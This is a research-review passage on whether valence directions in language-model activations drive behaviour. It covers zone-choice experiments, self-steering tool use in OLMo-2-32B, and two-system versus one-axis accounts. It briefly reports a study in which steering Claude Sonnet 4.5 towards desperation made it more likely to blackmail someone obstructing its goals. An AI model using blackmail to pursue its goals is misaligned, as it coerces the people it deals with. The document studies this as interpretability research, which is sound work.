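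### Do these directions motivate behaviour?

A direction in a model's activations can track good and bad without having much to do with seeking the good or avoiding the bad. Williams, writing in October 2026, argues that valence should motivate an agent to get more of what is pleasant and less of what is unpleasant, and that the main studies hardly tested this. Changes in tone, confidence and backtracking are not evidence of this motivation. A chess player can keep track of who is winning without feeling much pleasure or displeasure, and people often grow more anxious as they get closer to a goal.

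In Anthropic's study, steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 towards desperation made it more likely to blackmail someone who stood in the way of its goals. But steering it towards either happiness or sadness made blackmail less likely, so an emotion's position on the valence axis didn't determine its effect. The researchers steered only with vectors for particular emotions, not along the valence axis itself. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) makes the related criticism that emotions in animals reorganise attention, the speed of decisions and motivation, whereas Claude's emotion representations changed its output without reorganising these processes.

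Williams finds the best evidence of motivation in a study by Ren and colleagues, who let models end a conversation. Models were more likely to end the kinds of conversation they rated as making them less happy, but the strength of this relationship varied a good deal between models. The models may also have learned which topics are inappropriate, which could explain both their ratings and their decisions to end conversations. The experiment let models cut a conversation short but gave them no way to get more of one.

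None of the three main studies that Williams assesses tested whether a model acts to change its own internal state, as a person does by taking a painkiller. A month later, *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, by Cameron Berg and Caspar Kaiser, reported an experiment that tested this.

### Two zones with different hidden states

Berg and Kaiser built a valence vector by subtracting the average activations for short, negative first-person passages from those for positive ones. The positive passages covered contentment, absorption in a task, relief and serenity, and the negative ones covered distress, frustration, weariness and dread. In the main experiment, a model "visited" two zones with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, six times each, and wrote a few sentences about every visit. The researchers steered the model during visits to one zone but not the other. They then switched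 the steering off and asked the model which zone it would like to continue in.

The model chose the steered zone more often under positive steering and less often under negative steering. One simple explanation is that the model can read its own descriptions when it chooses. When steered towards dread, for example, it writes about oppressive silence and flickering lights.

To rule this out, Berg and Kaiser had the model write all the descriptions without steering. They then had it reread the finished text, steering only while it processed the visits to one zone. The words were therefore the same in every condition, and only the key-value cache differed. This cache holds the intermediate results that a language model stores for each token it reads and uses later.

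They measured the choice as

$$m = \log p_S - \log p_U,$$

where $p_S$ and $p_U$ are the probabilities of naming the steered and unsteered zones. If steering changed an even choice to 73 percent against 27, for example, $m$ would rise from 0 to about 1. In OLMo-2-32B, $m$ rose steadily with the steering dose even though the text was fixed. Random directions of the same size had much smaller effects, centred near zero. In most models, steering left the ability to repeat the descriptions word for word intact, so the effect probably isn't due to damaged memory of the text.

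The effect was robust in five of the seven models, but not in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B. When Berg and Kaiser asked which zone the model would rather avoid, the effect reversed in all five, as expected if the stored state makes a zone better or worse. They also averaged the results from both questions, flipping the sign for avoidance. On this average, the valence vector had a larger effect than the strongest of 24 random directions in all seven models. But in Qwen3-32B all of that effect came from the question about avoiding, and in Gemma-3-27B it shrank at the largest doses.

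The value seems to belong to the zone more than to the visitor. Berg and Kaiser rewrote the visits so that someone called Maya made them, and steered the model while it read about them. In the three models they tested, this shifted the model's own choice of zone about as much as steering it during its own visits had. It also changed the model's prediction of what a third person, who had visited neither zone, would choose. Anthropic's researchers similarly found that Claude uses the same emotion representations for itself, the user and fictional characters. The pain direction, by contrast, responds differently to harm aimed at the model than to a user's suffering.

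Across four versions of OLMo-2-32B saved at successive stages of training, the effect of hidden valence on choice was nearly absent after pretraining, small after supervised fine-tuning and close to full strength after DPO. The valence vector hardly changed between stages. The pretrained model may have been bad at answering a question about zones, since it also made little use of the visible descriptions. That explanation is weaker for the supervised model, which had already learned to follow instructions. DPO seems to have connected an existing valence representation to choice, just as maze training connected new outcomes to an existing axis.

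The experiment provides much of the link between valence and choice that Williams found missing, at least for choices between meaningless labels. It can't show whether the model has one axis or two channels, because building a vector as positive minus negative assumes a single axis. In a two-channel model, adding the vector would raise the good signal and lower the bad one, so the model's choices would look much as they would with one axis. Bianco and Shiller's vector, pleasure minus pain, has the same limitation.

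Berg and Kaiser already have 96 neutral passages, which they used to remove directions that vary a lot in ordinary text and to set the scale of the steering doses. Researchers could subtract the average of these neutral passages from the positive and negative passages separately to get a vector for each. They could then steer with each vector alone, and then with both in the same zone. If the model represents only the difference between good and bad, adding both vectors in equal amounts should leave it with no preference and no trace of either.

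### Removing negative steering without seeking positive steering

Berg and Kaiser also gave OLMo-2-32B control over its own steering. The model first wrote two replies without steering and two with an unexplained "adjustment", which was the valence vector at some dose. It then had eight opportunities to use two tools, one that applied the adjustment to its next reply and one that cleared it. There was no steering at the first opportunity, but from the second onwards the adjustment was active unless the model changed it.

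The model cleared negative steering on about 35 percent of turns at full strength and about 21 percent at half strength. It cleared positive steering on 4 to 5 percent of turns and random directions on about 7 percent. In one conversation, it cleared the steering in the same reply where it wrote that, as an AI, it had no personal experiences.

The model showed no comparable tendency to choose positive steering. After receiving the full positive dose, it applied the steering at the first opportunity in 13.5 percent of conversations, compared with 6.5 percent for random directions and 10 percent with no steering. The difference from the no-steering group was well within chance. The model also rarely applied the adjustment at later opportunities.

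A single axis with a threshold could make a model escape bad states but ignore good ones, a pattern that in an animal might suggest separate systems. Suppose a model has one number for how things are going, which is +0.3 without steering, and uses a tool to clear any adjustment when the number drops below zero. Negative steering that takes the number to −0.7 triggers the tool. Positive steering that takes it to +1.3 doesn't, and at +0.3 nothing prompts the model to seek more. OLMo's descriptions without steering were mildly positive, as in this example.

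The two halves of the experiment also differ in ways that favour removal. A model under negative steering can detect that its latest reply has gone wrong, and an undocumented adjustment is an obvious possible cause. To seek positive steering, it has to recall an earlier reply, attribute its tone to the adjustment and decide that more would be worthwhile. Assistants also ordinarily fix faults, but they don't ordinarily try to improve their mood in the middle of a technical task. Berg and Kaiser didn't separate the effects of the visible text and the hidden state here, so the model may have been reacting to what it had written.

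In the two-zone experiment, positive steering drew the same model towards a zone, so the asymmetry appeared when the model had to use a tool but not in every choice. Berg and Kaiser mention a similar pattern in Black and Bloom's study of two Qwen models that could apply steering vectors to themselves. The models usually didn't do this during tasks, but sometimes did when a simulated user kept rejecting their work.

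Better evidence for two systems would be one intervention that stopped OLMo from clearing negative steering but left it drawn to positively steered zones, and another that did the reverse. Removing the positive-minus-negative vector couldn't provide this evidence, because it would remove both ends of the scale at once. Removing the positive or negative vector separately, each measured relative to neutral passages, might provide it, unless the two vectors point in opposite directions along the same line.
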